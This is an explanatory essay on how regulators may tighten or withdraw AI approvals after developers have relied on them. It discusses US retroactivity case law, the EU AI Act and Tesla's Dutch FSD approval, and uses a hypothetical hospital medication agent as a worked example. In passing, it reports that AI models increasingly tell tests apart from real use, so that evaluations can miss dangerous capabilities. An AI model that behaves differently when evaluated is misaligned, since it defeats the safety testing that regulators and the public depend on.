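# Revising AI safety rules after developers have relied on earlier regulatory approvals

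## What an approval of an AI system promises, and who relies on it

Regulators approve some AI systems before anyone may sell or use them, as they have long done with medicines, aircraft and cars. An approval is any official act that allows a company to market a system or a customer to use it, such as a licence, permit, certificate or clearance. Developers invest money because they have an approval, and customers build their work around the product. Sometimes the regulator later learns that the system is more dangerous than it had thought and must decide whether to tighten the rules, for whom and how fast. People who relied on the approval will object to paying for the change. Lawyers use the term "reliance interest" for what people stand to lose because they invested or acted on the basis of an earlier official position.

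Regulators faced this problem with power plants, chemicals and medical devices long before AI. The main difference with AI is that the facts behind an approval can change within months.

### Why approvals of AI systems go out of date

A regulator examines a system as it stands on a certain date, but the system's abilities may grow afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, trace a growing part of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that such enhancements scale much further with reasoning models, because a user can often buy more capability by paying for more computation.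 A deployment may also acquire new tools or duties after its evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. For example, software that suggests drug doses to a pharmacist poses a different kind of risk once a hospital lets it place the orders.

The evidence about an AI system changes after approval even if the system stays the same. Tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in use, and Bengio and colleagues give two medical examples. In one study, tuning language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.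 Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous capability entirely.

In *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Davies and Smakman (2024) compared AI with medicines, finance and carbon emissions and concluded that regulators need to keep monitoring AI systems after approving them. They concede that such monitoring has not worked particularly well in some of the sectors they studied, which they attribute partly to a lack of resources.

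Developers also update their systems after approval. A regulator cannot avoid this problem by freezing the approved version, because conditions in the world drift away from the model's training data and its performance decays (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026, *Update Opacity*). The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires a new assessment when an update to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification". This means a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Many retrainings and recalibrations do not meet this definition. It therefore seems quite possible for a system to move a long way from the version the regulator examined through a series of updates, none of which reopens the approval.

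Regulators therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for firm evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that the dilemma is false because regulators get more than one chance. They consider it normal and necessary to change the rules for an evolving technology as knowledge improves. That seems right, but their argument does not address the company that spent money under the first version of a rule before it was revised. The strength of that company's complaint depends a good deal on what the regulator had told it.

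### How firm a promise each official signal makes

Officials can indicate in many ways that an AI system is lawful, and some of these commit them much more than others. The commitment is firmest when the authority has examined one applicant's facts and bound itself to the result. The usual order, from firmest to weakest, is as follows.

1. An individual licence names one holder and permits one activity, normally on conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, issues permits to companies such as Waymo to run driverless cars on public roads.

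2. A certificate for a type of product covers every unit that matches the design the authority examined. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issued one on 10 April 2026 for Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD (Supervised). Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, describes it as a provisional national type approval.

3. In a binding interpretation, the authority tells an applicant how the law applies to stated facts and holds itself to that answer if the facts were true and complete. The private letter rulings of the US tax service are the familiar model. AI regulation has no well-known equivalent.

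4. An advisory opinion answers the same sort of question, but the authority keeps the right to change its mind. The US Federal Trade Commission gives such opinions to businesses and can rescind them. Here too a prominent AI example is hard to find.

5. Guidance goes to everyone at once, and its drafters have examined nobody's facts. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes close to this: it is a voluntary framework that helps companies comply with the AI Act, and by the count of Bengio and colleagues more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025.

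6. In pre-release testing without objection, government experts try out a model and the developer then releases it. The US and UK AI safety institutes did this in 2024 with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither institute had the power to license the model or to block it, so the absence of an objection gave no permission.

7. Non-enforcement means that a rule applies but the authority chooses not to act on it for now. A pilot scheme at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks like a case of this. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a secondary account, describes the government as letting medical AI reach patients first and prove its safety later.

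8. Silence is the weakest. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards, a contrast that RDW itself draws with the European system. Tesla's American customers were therefore using FSD (Supervised) without any prior approval. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, later demanded records on the software and gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to produce some of them.

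The order is only a rule of thumb. A licence that the regulator may withdraw at will can protect its holder less than a clear written assurance from a senior official. The legal tests for reliance in the US, the EU and the UK all depend on more than what the document is called.

Tesla's certificate shows that even an approval near the top of the list can leave the regulator considerable room to act later. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority studied the system for more than 18 months, with over 1,000 test runs of its own and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. It concluded that the software met the requirements, but raised Tesla's reporting duty from once a year to once a month for the time being. It can also investigate further or impose measures on the manufacturer. RDW's description of the system also became slightly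 more cautious, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" when it announced the approval to "at least as safe as" in its June explanation.

That explanation followed a dispute over the safety figures Tesla gave to the Dutch regulator, RDW. Reuters had reported that independent researchers considered the figures misleading. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW denied that the data were misleading and pointed to its own tests, according to *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026). By RDW's count, nearly 40,000 cars with the software had by then driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without a relevant incident.

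Five months later the rules for those cars did become stricter, though by another route. The software had let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the legal limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in that margin to 10%. According to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Germany had made the cut a condition of its support in the coming vote on EU-wide approval, and RDW saw no need to amend the approval document. So a change that plainly bears on safety went through without altering the written approval. The vote may take place on 15 December, according to *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a European road-safety group. Tesla had good reason to cooperate because it still wanted other governments' support, but a developer that already holds every approval it needs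 has less reason to make such changes voluntarily.

### Who relies on an approval

The developer relies on the approval directly when it hires staff, signs contracts and installs the product, and much of that spending is worthless elsewhere. Its investors rely on the approval indirectly, and often on the further approvals they expect to follow. When the Dutch decision came out, The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) was already discussing an extension to Germany, France and Italy within weeks, but the EU-wide vote was still to come in early December. An investor who had counted on an extension within weeks was relying on a forecast, which is much weaker than relying on the certificate.

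Business customers also rely on an approval, though less visibly. A hospital that adopts an AI system redesigns its routines, and its staff gradually learn when to trust the output and when to check it. Ferrario and Hatherley stress that what staff learn is specific to one version of the system. After an update, a clinician may keep relying on habits that fit the old version. A safety fix therefore burdens customers even if the developer pays for all of it, and a regulator that counts only the developer's expenses will underestimate that burden.

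Other authorities also rely on approvals, and an error in one will affect more people as more regulators adopt it. According to IT之家, nine more EU countries had adopted the Dutch decision by November, and RDW had to notify each of them of the changes to the software. Traficom was more cautious and set out to make its own assessment of the system's safety in Finnish conditions.

Finally, the public relies on the regulator to protect it. Most patients and pedestrians never read an approval, but they behave as though somebody competent had checked the system. Davies and Smakman note that British opinion surveys routinely find that people expect AI to be regulated, and that an independent regulator is the most popular choice. This reliance is easy to overlook in a dispute over a new rule, because the developer can produce accounts and contracts, while the people the old rule would injure usually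 do not yet know that they will be injured.

### The vocabulary of changing a rule

A new rule can be retroactive in two senses. Primary retroactivity means that the rule changes the legal consequences of past conduct. For example, a town might lower a speed limit in March and then fine people for exceeding the new limit in February. Secondary retroactivity means that the rule governs only future conduct but reduces the value of earlier investments or approvals. If the town bans wood stoves from next winter, it doesn't penalize anyone for using one last winter, but a family that bought a stove last year loses most of what it paid.

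Justice Antonin Scalia drew the distinction in his concurrence in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital*, a Medicare payment case that the U.S. Supreme Court (1988) decided in the hospitals' favour. The government had applied a wage formula to costs that hospitals incurred while a different rule was in force, which Scalia regarded as changing the law of the past. He had no doubt that the government could apply the same formula to future costs, even if some hospitals had negotiated long-term labour and supply contracts under the old rule. That second situation is secondary retroactivity, and most disputes over tightening an AI approval will resemble it.

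Transition relief is any measure that softens a change of rule. One form is compensation, as when a city bars old diesel vans from its centre and pays their owners something towards a replacement. Grandfathering exempts existing things from the new rule, either permanently or until someone changes them. For example, a new building code might require gentler staircases but let the owner of an old house keep her steep one until she rebuilds. A phase-in gives existing things a fixed period to comply, as when landlords get two years to fit smoke alarms in flats they already let. An emergency may leave no time for any relief, a problem that the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models raised for AI.

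### The hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a regulator approves an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as giving answers, to manage medication orders in hospitals. The developer spends $40 million deploying it in 300 hospitals. A year later, tests reveal a serious failure.

A new safeguard would reduce expected harm (the probability of each injury multiplied by its cost) by $3 million a month. Building it into a new version would cost the developer $5 million, while retrofitting the version already in use would cost $20 million. The current version has 12 months of service left.

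The product is imaginary, but the setting is real. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before marketing and monitoring afterwards. A developer could easily win approval for such an agent while the regulator was still deciding what to require of it.

If the regulator requires the safeguard for all use from next month, that is secondary retroactivity, because the order doesn't affect the past year but makes the $40 million deployment worth less. A fine for running the agent without the safeguard during that year, while the approval was in force, would be primary retroactivity. The regulator could instead grandfather the present version for its last 12 months and require the safeguard only in the new one, or phase the requirement in over, say, six months. Patients would bear the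 extra risk during any delay. Tesla could send its lower speed margin to cars as a software update, but the hospital developer faces a retrofit bill equal to half of what it spent on deployment, so it has a strong reason to fight the order.

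## Checking the power to reopen an approval and to apply new rules to the past

The hospital developer's most useful first argument is that the regulator has no power to make the order, because a court that accepts this does not have to decide whether the safeguard is worth having. Any holder of a US federal approval can make this argument, since federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Under Section 558 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an agency may issue an order or impose a sanction only within its delegated authority. A regulator must also check how far back its power goes, since a power to change future rules does not usually include a power to change rules retroactively.

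### Express and implied powers in the United States

Some statutes expressly let a regulator revise an approval. For example, the FCC, the US communications regulator, may modify a radio licence if it judges that the change would serve the public interest and gives the holder notice. A company that accepts a licence on those terms has little basis for claiming it was promised that the licence would never change.

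If a statute doesn't address reopening approvals, agencies rely on an implied power to reconsider their own decisions. American courts have long accepted this power, reasoning that whoever can decide can also reconsider, but they differ on how long it lasts. Some decisions limit it to the period for appealing the original decision, and others allow a "reasonable" time. The hospital regulator, acting a year after approval, would probably be too late under the first rule and would have to defend a year as reasonable under the second.

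An agency also cannot use its implied power to reopen an approval when Congress has supplied a procedure for correcting the mistake. The FDA lost on this point in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014), a case about a knee implant. It was decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulators. The case is a close precedent for withdrawing clearance from an AI medical device.

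### The knee implant that lost its clearance

ReGen Biologics made the Collagen Scaffold, a mesh of cow collagen for surgeons to use in reinforcing damaged knee cartilage. US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new device starts in Class III, the strictest, and needs full approval, which generally takes extensive clinical research. It can move to Class I or II if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a device already in that class. An equivalence review took the agency roughly 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full approval, which makes this route very valuable to manufacturers.

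ReGen applied for full approval in 2004, withdrew the application and tried the quicker route. The FDA rejected its first two submissions. Four members of Congress from New Jersey, the company's home state, wrote to the head of the FDA with concerns about the review, and company representatives met senior officials. When ReGen submitted a third time, the agency's staff again recommended refusal. The director of the device centre instead convened an outside panel, which found the mesh as safe and effective as the comparison devices, and he cleared it in December 2008.

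A few months later the Wall Street Journal alleged that political pressure had skewed the review. An internal investigation found departures from normal procedure. A new team of reviewers concluded that the mesh was not equivalent, and a second panel generally considered it safe but had some doubts about whether it worked. In March 2011 the FDA rescinded the clearance, which forced ReGen to take the product off the market. The company went bankrupt, and its successor, Ivy Sports Medicine, continued the lawsuit.

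The FDA conceded that it could have used a section of the device law that allowed it to reclassify a device based on new information, after public notice and comment. Instead, it had relied on its implied power to correct an error. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, wrote for a two-judge majority that using the implied power was unlawful. Revoking the equivalence finding automatically put the mesh back in Class III, so the agency had in effect reclassified it without following the steps Congress required. Kavanaugh added that notice and comment helps agencies avoid mistakes and treat companies fairly.

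In dissent, Judge Nina Pillard read the reclassification section as dealing with new evidence about a device, whereas the FDA was admitting that its first decision had been wrong on the evidence it already had. She also objected that the majority had made mistakes hard to correct, since the FDA could clear a device without notice and comment but needed notice and comment to withdraw the clearance. An uncorrected error would then spread, because later devices can be cleared by comparison with one already cleared. The FDA said it had rescinded about 50 equivalence findings, never through reclassification.

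On policy, Pillard seems to have the better argument, at least for software that many later products may copy. The majority's rule is more acceptable if the statutory procedure is quick. Kavanaugh thought it could be, and pointed out that an agency may skip notice and comment in some urgent cases. But when the court ruled, the FDA was using the procedure to reclassify two types of surgical mesh, covering more than 100 devices. It published its proposal in May 2014 and didn't finish until January 2016.

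Suppose the FDA had cleared the hospital agent in Class II as equivalent to some older product. The tests that revealed the failure are new information, so the reclassification section would apply. After *Ivy Sports*, the agency could not just declare the clearance a mistake. If reclassification took as long as it did for surgical mesh, it would outlast the 12 months of service the current version has left. The FDA would do better to look for another express power, such as the power to order recalls of dangerous devices, or to show that the case was urgent enough to skip public comment.

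The answer might change if the developer had hidden failed tests from the regulator. The D.C. Circuit left open in *American Methyl*, and again later in *Ivy Sports*, whether an agency keeps its implied power when an approval involved fraud or other misconduct. In *Ivy Sports*, the court said that any such exception would require a clear legal or ethical violation. It found the review imperfect but saw no such violation, and noted that no senior FDA leader, ReGen executive or member of Congress had been disciplined over the affair. A regulator that suspects deception should therefore establish who deceived it before relying on this exception.

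The ruling came too late to help ReGen itself much. The company lost its clearance in 2011, and by the time the court restored the legal position in 2014, it was already bankrupt. A developer whose product has only a year left on the market would probably fare no better unless a judge suspended the order early in the case.

### Notice and a hearing before withdrawal

Even a regulator with a clear power to withdraw a licence usually has to warn the holder first. Before an agency begins proceedings, section 558(c) requires it to give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify withdrawal, and then a chance to show or achieve compliance. The agency may skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. US administrative law defines a licence broadly enough to include most permits, certificates and approvals, so the section would cover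 the hospital agent.

The warning need not take long. *Opportunity for compliance*, a rule from ATF, the federal agency that licenses explosives dealers, allows 15 days to respond. In the hospital example, where expected harm is $3 million a month, a 15-day wait would mean about $1.5 million in expected harm to patients. That harm matters, but it is small compared with the harm from the delay that would follow if a court threw out the withdrawal for lack of notice. The regulator should probably give the warning unless the failure is so acute that even a two-week delay would be indefensible.

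The right to "achieve compliance" applies only if the developer has failed to meet a requirement. If the original approval did not address the safeguard, the developer is already compliant, and the regulator needs a new rule or a changed condition before it can fault the developer for not having the safeguard. A general rule for all hospital agents would go through rulemaking, where notice is public and section 558(c) probably does not apply.

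The Constitution also protects a developer who has an "entitlement" to the licence, because the government may not take property away without due process. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how US law would treat restrictions on dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) think courts are unlikely to find such an entitlement before a model exists. But they warn that money already spent on the design could create an expectation of one even before training, so legislation should name the stage at which the entitlement begins.

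Mark and Scher rely mainly on *Board of Regents v. Roth*, a 1972 Supreme Court case about David Roth, who taught at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year contract. The university did not renew it and gave him neither reasons nor a hearing. The Court held that he was owed neither, because he had only a hope of renewal and his contract gave him no claim to a second year. On the same reasoning, a developer with a three-year approval has no claim to a fourth year. Mark and Scher therefore suggest licences that lapse unless the holder renews them. Section 558(c) weakens this approach somewhat, because a holder who applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps the old licence until the agency decides.

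Mark and Scher use *Bell v. Burson* (1971) to judge how much procedure a developer can expect. Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible claims, without asking whether they were likely to be at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing on likely fault before the suspension. Mark and Scher infer that a court may require a hearing on an AI company's fault before the company loses its licence. This seems doubtful when a regulator withdraws a licence on safety grounds, because the regulator is alleging that the product is dangerous and need not accuse the developer of anything. Mark and Scher concede that it is unclear how the case would apply outside questions of liability.

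Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of error and how far extra steps would reduce it, and the public interest, including the burden of those steps. In the hospital example, the developer clearly has an entitlement, since the approval is in force and the developer has spent $40 million on deployment. The most likely error is a faulty test. A hearing confined to the test results would address that risk with little added burden, and the regulator could hold it during the notice period. Mark and Scher note that courts have not required a prior hearing in some urgent cases, including a 1908 case about the seizure of diseased food, and they expect courts to extend this to imminent danger from AI.

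### When an agency rereads its statute

An agency sometimes tightens the rules without claiming any new power, by deciding that its statute has meant something stricter all along. For example, a regulator that approved the hospital agent under a provision for software that "supports" a clinician might later read that word to exclude software that places orders by itself. Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted such a change if the statute was ambiguous and the new reading was reasonable. Under this doctrine, called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case, an agency could also return to its earlier reading if that was reasonable too.

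The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now use their own judgement about what a statute means, and according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding (2024), they may not defer to an agency just because the text is ambiguous. They may still learn from the agency's experience. An agency's reading carries most weight if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since, so a sudden rereading would carry less.

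Lawyers disagree about whether this helps companies that rely on regulators. In the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Loper Bright Relentless Summary* (2024), Andy Mergen expects the Court's decisions to bring "instability" for industries that depend on clear signals from regulators. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, blamed *Chevron* for instability because it let agencies change course so freely. Both views have some merit. The hospital developer is now better protected if the regulator reinterprets the word "supports". But it can rely less on the original, lenient reading, because a competitor or an injured patient may persuade a court that this reading was wrong from the start.

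*Loper Bright* matters less if Congress has explicitly left a judgement to the agency, for example by telling it to require "appropriate" safeguards. A court then decides how far the delegation extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. Mark and Scher find no such delegation for AI models in general. They conclude that Congress would have to grant the authority to license model releases, because no US agency has it now. They also want Congress to exempt the new regulator from notice and comment, because they consider ordinary procedure too slow. By their count, federal paperwork rules alone can delay an agency by up to 208 days when it wants to collect new information from companies. The exemption would remove the protection that Kavanaugh valued in *Ivy Sports*, and a short comment period might be a better compromise for decisions that can wait a few weeks.

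### Express powers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out these powers more explicitly. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products already on sale, must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's requirements, the authority must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period the authority sets, which can be no longer than 15 working days. If the company does not act adequately, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market, and other member states or the European Commission can then object.

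The choice between these measures matters to a developer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, shows that "withdrawal" only stops further supply, while "recall" includes disabling a system that customers already have. Withdrawing the hospital agent would leave it running in all 300 hospitals, so a regulator worried about patients there would need to order a correction or a recall.

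Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. The authority must order the developer to remove the risk by a deadline the authority sets, and the Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified. The developer cannot refuse on the ground that it complied with the law. This power would be very useful to the regulator in the hospital example, where tests have revealed a failure that the original assessment missed.

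The hospital agent is probably also a medical device. The AI Act's procedures do not apply if the product's own safety law already contains equivalent ones, so the authority might have to act under the EU medical-device rules instead. Those rules also cover devices that present an unacceptable risk, so the outcome would probably be much the same.

Articles 79 and 82 apply to one system at a time. To tighten the rules for a whole group of systems, the Commission can amend certain parts of the Act by "delegated act", a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a fixed period. It can add uses to the list of high-risk systems in Annex III, but only within the areas already listed, and only if the new use is at least as risky as the existing ones. It can also change the training compute threshold, which the legislators set at 10<sup>25</sup> operations,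 above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Adding a new area to Annex III or a new practice to the Act's list of prohibitions requires ordinary legislation.

The 2026 amendments added a power that may loosen the rules. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection, according to Osborne Clarke's text. A developer planning a hospital product therefore faces rules that could become stricter or looser. Article 111, the Act's transitional provision, partly determines whether a new requirement applies to systems already in use.

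### How far back a new rule may reach

*Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital*, the Medicare case in which Scalia distinguished primary from secondary retroactivity, also limits American agencies' power to make retroactive rules. The government had issued its wage formula in 1981, but a court struck it down because the government had skipped notice and comment. In 1984 the government reissued the formula, effective from 1981, and sought to recover about $2 million from a group of hospitals. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency with general rulemaking power cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly authorizes it to. The Medicare statute provided for "retroactive corrective adjustments", but the Court took this to mean corrections to individual hospitals' payments.

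Scalia reached the same result but relied instead on the statutory definition of a rule as a statement of "future effect". He added that a court could still strike down a forward-looking rule as arbitrary if it made a substantial past investment worthless.

Under *Bowen*, the hospital regulator could not make a rule this year that fines the developer for running the agent without the safeguard last year, unless its statute clearly allowed such a rule. It could fine the developer for breaking a condition that was already part of the approval, because it would be applying the law in force when the developer acted. Declaring the approval void from the outset would be riskier, because it would make a year of authorized use unlawful after the fact, which looks like primary retroactivity.

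Congress has more freedom than an agency. According to the encyclopedia entry *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)*, it may generally legislate for the past if its intention is clear, and disputes arise when a statute doesn't specify whether it applies to the past. Barbara Landgraf had suffered sexual harassment at work, and her appeal was pending when Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which first allowed people in her position to claim compensatory damages. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that she could not rely on the Act. A court first checks whether Congress specified which cases the statute covers. If it did not, the court asks whether applying the statute would impair rights that a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct or attach new duties to completed transactions. If so, the court presumes that the statute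 does not apply.

Suppose Congress responded to the hospital failure with a statute making developers pay damages to patients injured by such software if it lacked the safeguard, and the statute didn't mention dates. *Landgraf* would protect the developer from this liability for the year before the statute, but the developer could still be liable for running the unmodified agent afterwards, even though it was installed earlier. The Court said explicitly that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on earlier law.

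### Changing the rule by deciding a case

Agencies also make new rules when they decide individual cases, and such a decision normally applies to what the parties have already done. *Bowen* does not settle how far agencies may apply new rules to past conduct in this way. The usual test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. National Labor Relations Board* (1972), which arose from a strike at a Coca-Cola bottling plant in Dallas.

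When the strike at the Dallas company ended in November 1966, the settled rule let employers treat permanently replaced strikers like any other job applicants. The company filled 242 vacancies over the following months without seeking out the former strikers. In June 1968 the labour board announced in another case, *Laidlaw*, that employers must offer such vacancies to former strikers. It then applied the new rule to the company's conduct in 1966 and 1967 and ordered back pay.

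The court weighed five considerations. In the hospital example, they would apply if the regulator declared that running the agent without the safeguard had always been unlawful and fined the developer for the past year.

| Consideration | The bottling company | The hospital developer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the first case under the new rule? | No, *Laidlaw* came first | Yes, which favours the regulator |
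| Does the rule break with settled practice or fill a gap? | It broke with an explicit rule | It breaks with the regulator's own approval |
| How far did the party rely on the old rule? | It followed its lawyers' advice throughout | It spent $40 million on deployment |
| How heavy is the burden? | Back pay and reinstatement | Depends on the fine |
| How much does the statute's purpose need retroactive effect? | Little, as the company showed no hostility to the union | Little, as a fine cannot undo last year's injuries |

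The bottling company won for the period before December 1967. A Supreme Court decision that month on a related point gave employers reason to expect a change, and the court allowed the board to consider back pay for vacancies after 15 January 1968. Under the same approach, the hospital developer's case would depend partly on when it received the first serious warning. If the regulator had told it in month eight that the tests looked bad, its claim to have relied on the approval during the last four months would be much weaker.

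On these considerations, the developer would probably defeat a fine for the period before any warning. A company that had relied only on the regulator's silence would be less likely to succeed, because the new decision would fill a gap in the law without contradicting anything. The outcome also depends on where the developer sues. The legal website Syfert lists a 2020 decision in which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, noted that other circuits use the five-part test but that the Fifth Circuit had not adopted it.

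### Rules that make an existing licence less valuable

An order that applies only from a future date is much harder to challenge. The D.C. Circuit's *Mobile Relay Associates v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006) concerned a band of radio frequencies that police and fire services shared with commercial operators. Newer cellular-type networks were interfering with emergency calls, and in 2004 the FCC ordered the incompatible systems into separate parts of the band. Skitronics, which ran radio systems for taxi and trucking companies, had bought eight area licences at auction, expecting that it could later convert them to the more profitable cellular technology. The order removed that option in the frequencies Skitronics held. The FCC later let the company move to other frequencies and convert, but only if it finished by March 2011.

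Skitronics argued that the FCC had retroactively impaired what it had paid for. The court disagreed, because the order changed only what the company could do in future. It observed that most economic regulation would be unworkable if every law that disappointed somebody's expectations were suspect. A rule with secondary retroactivity stands if it is reasonable, and it was plainly reasonable to separate the systems to protect emergency calls. The court also rejected a claim by another operator, Mobile Relay, over customers it expected to lose in the move, and held that the licences were not property for which the Constitution requires compensation. A licence holder may still have a right to notice or a hearing, since due process can protect an entitlement that the government need not pay for.

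The hospital regulator is in a similar position. Requiring the safeguard from next month would protect patients without applying the rule to the past year. The $20 million retrofit is expensive, but it keeps the deployment in use, and the safeguard could avert up to $36 million in expected harm over the version's remaining 12 months. A court would probably find such an order reasonable if the regulator explained it properly. The developer would have a stronger case if it needed, say, four months to build the retrofit. An order that switched off the agent in 300 hospitals during that time would be closer to the rule Scalia warned about, and the regulator would need a good reason for refusing to allow the extra time.

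## Explaining a reversal so that a US court will uphold it

A regulator with clear power to tighten an approval can still lose in court if it explains the change badly. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general US statute on how federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". When an agency reverses itself, courts apply the change-in-position doctrine, under which the agency must admit that it is changing its position, give good reasons and consider serious reliance interests. Most federal regulators must meet this test, but export-control decisions are largely exempt.

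The FDA and other agencies can change their positions midstream. Hall's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, a commentary for food and drug lawyers, says a common complaint is that the FDA cannot do this. Four Supreme Court cases from 2009 to 2025 show how fully agencies have to explain a change.

### Swearing on live television

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). The FCC enforces a ban on indecent broadcasts. For years it treated a swear word used as an exclamation as indecent only if the speaker used it deliberately and repeatedly. FCC staff therefore found nothing indecent when the singer Bono swore once during the Golden Globe Awards on NBC. In 2004 the full commission overruled them and announced that a single use could be indecent. It then applied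 the new policy to two earlier awards shows on Fox, in which Cher and Nicole Richie had sworn.

The broadcasters had the most to lose, and Fox's lawyers pointed out that for almost 30 years the FCC had not considered isolated expletives indecent. A federal appeals court in New York sided with the broadcasters. It wanted the FCC to show why its reasons for the old rule were no longer decisive and why the new rule served the statute at least as well.

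The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that an agency does not have to convince a court that its new policy is better than the old one. The new policy must be lawful, the agency must have good reasons for it, and the agency must believe it is better, which a deliberate change normally shows. The agency must also acknowledge that it is changing its policy. In some cases it must explain the change more fully, such as when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy.

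The FCC won because it had openly declared its earlier rulings "no longer good law" and had sensible reasons for the change. It argued that an expletive offends because of its sexual meaning, however the speaker uses it, and that new technology had made it easier to bleep out a word. It also imposed no penalty for broadcasts that the old policy would have allowed, so no one could complain of being punished without warning. Withholding penalties in such cases is a sensible precaution given the limits on retroactivity.

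The FCC had no studies showing that a single swear word harms children. The Supreme Court excused this because nobody could run a controlled experiment on the question, but it distinguished cases in which an agency could readily obtain the data. An AI regulator usually can obtain it by testing the system. The hospital regulator would also have to give the fuller explanation, because it once found the agent safe and the developer then spent $40 million.

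### Thirty-three years of overtime practice

The US Department of Labor lost the next case, *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), at the Supreme Court because it gave almost no reasons for reversing its position. The case concerned service advisors, car dealership employees who meet customers and sell them repairs. Federal law exempts some dealership staff from overtime pay. In 1970 the department said service advisors were not exempt, but several courts disagreed, and in 1978 it began treating them as exempt. In 2008 it proposed to write the exemption into its regulations, but its final rule in 2011 said service advisors were not exempt.

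By then dealers had treated service advisors as exempt for 33 years and had negotiated pay on that basis. The new rule could force them to restructure pay across the industry and expose some of them to large overtime claims. The department acknowledged the dealers' reliance and said it had carefully considered all the comments. It gave little reason for the change beyond saying that the statute did not include these employees and that its own reading was reasonable. It never explained why the exemption should cover people who sell cars but not people who sell repairs.

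The Court held that this explanation was not enough after decades of reliance, and that the rule could not carry the force of law. It refused to supply better reasons for the department. It did not decide whether service advisors were owed overtime, and the case returned to the Court in 2018.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit how people would read the decision. She wrote that reliance may make a weak explanation more obvious, but it "does not overwhelm good reasons for a policy change". She added that the dealers' trade association had mentioned reliance only briefly, and that an agency need not discuss at length what others barely raise. The hospital developer should therefore give the regulator detailed figures while the decision is still open, because the regulator needs only a sentence to answer a bare claim that the industry has relied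 on the approval.

### A programme that promised its members nothing

Officials often state in an approval that it confers no rights and that they may change it at any time. The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows that they must still consider reliance on the approval.

In 2012 the department created DACA, a programme for people who had come to the United States illegally as children. Those who qualified could apply for two years of renewable protection from deportation, which also made them eligible for permission to work and some federal benefits. About 700,000 people joined. In 2017 the Attorney General advised that the programme was unlawful, and the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended it the next day. She allowed people whose protection expired within six months to renew once, and let everyone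 else's lapse.

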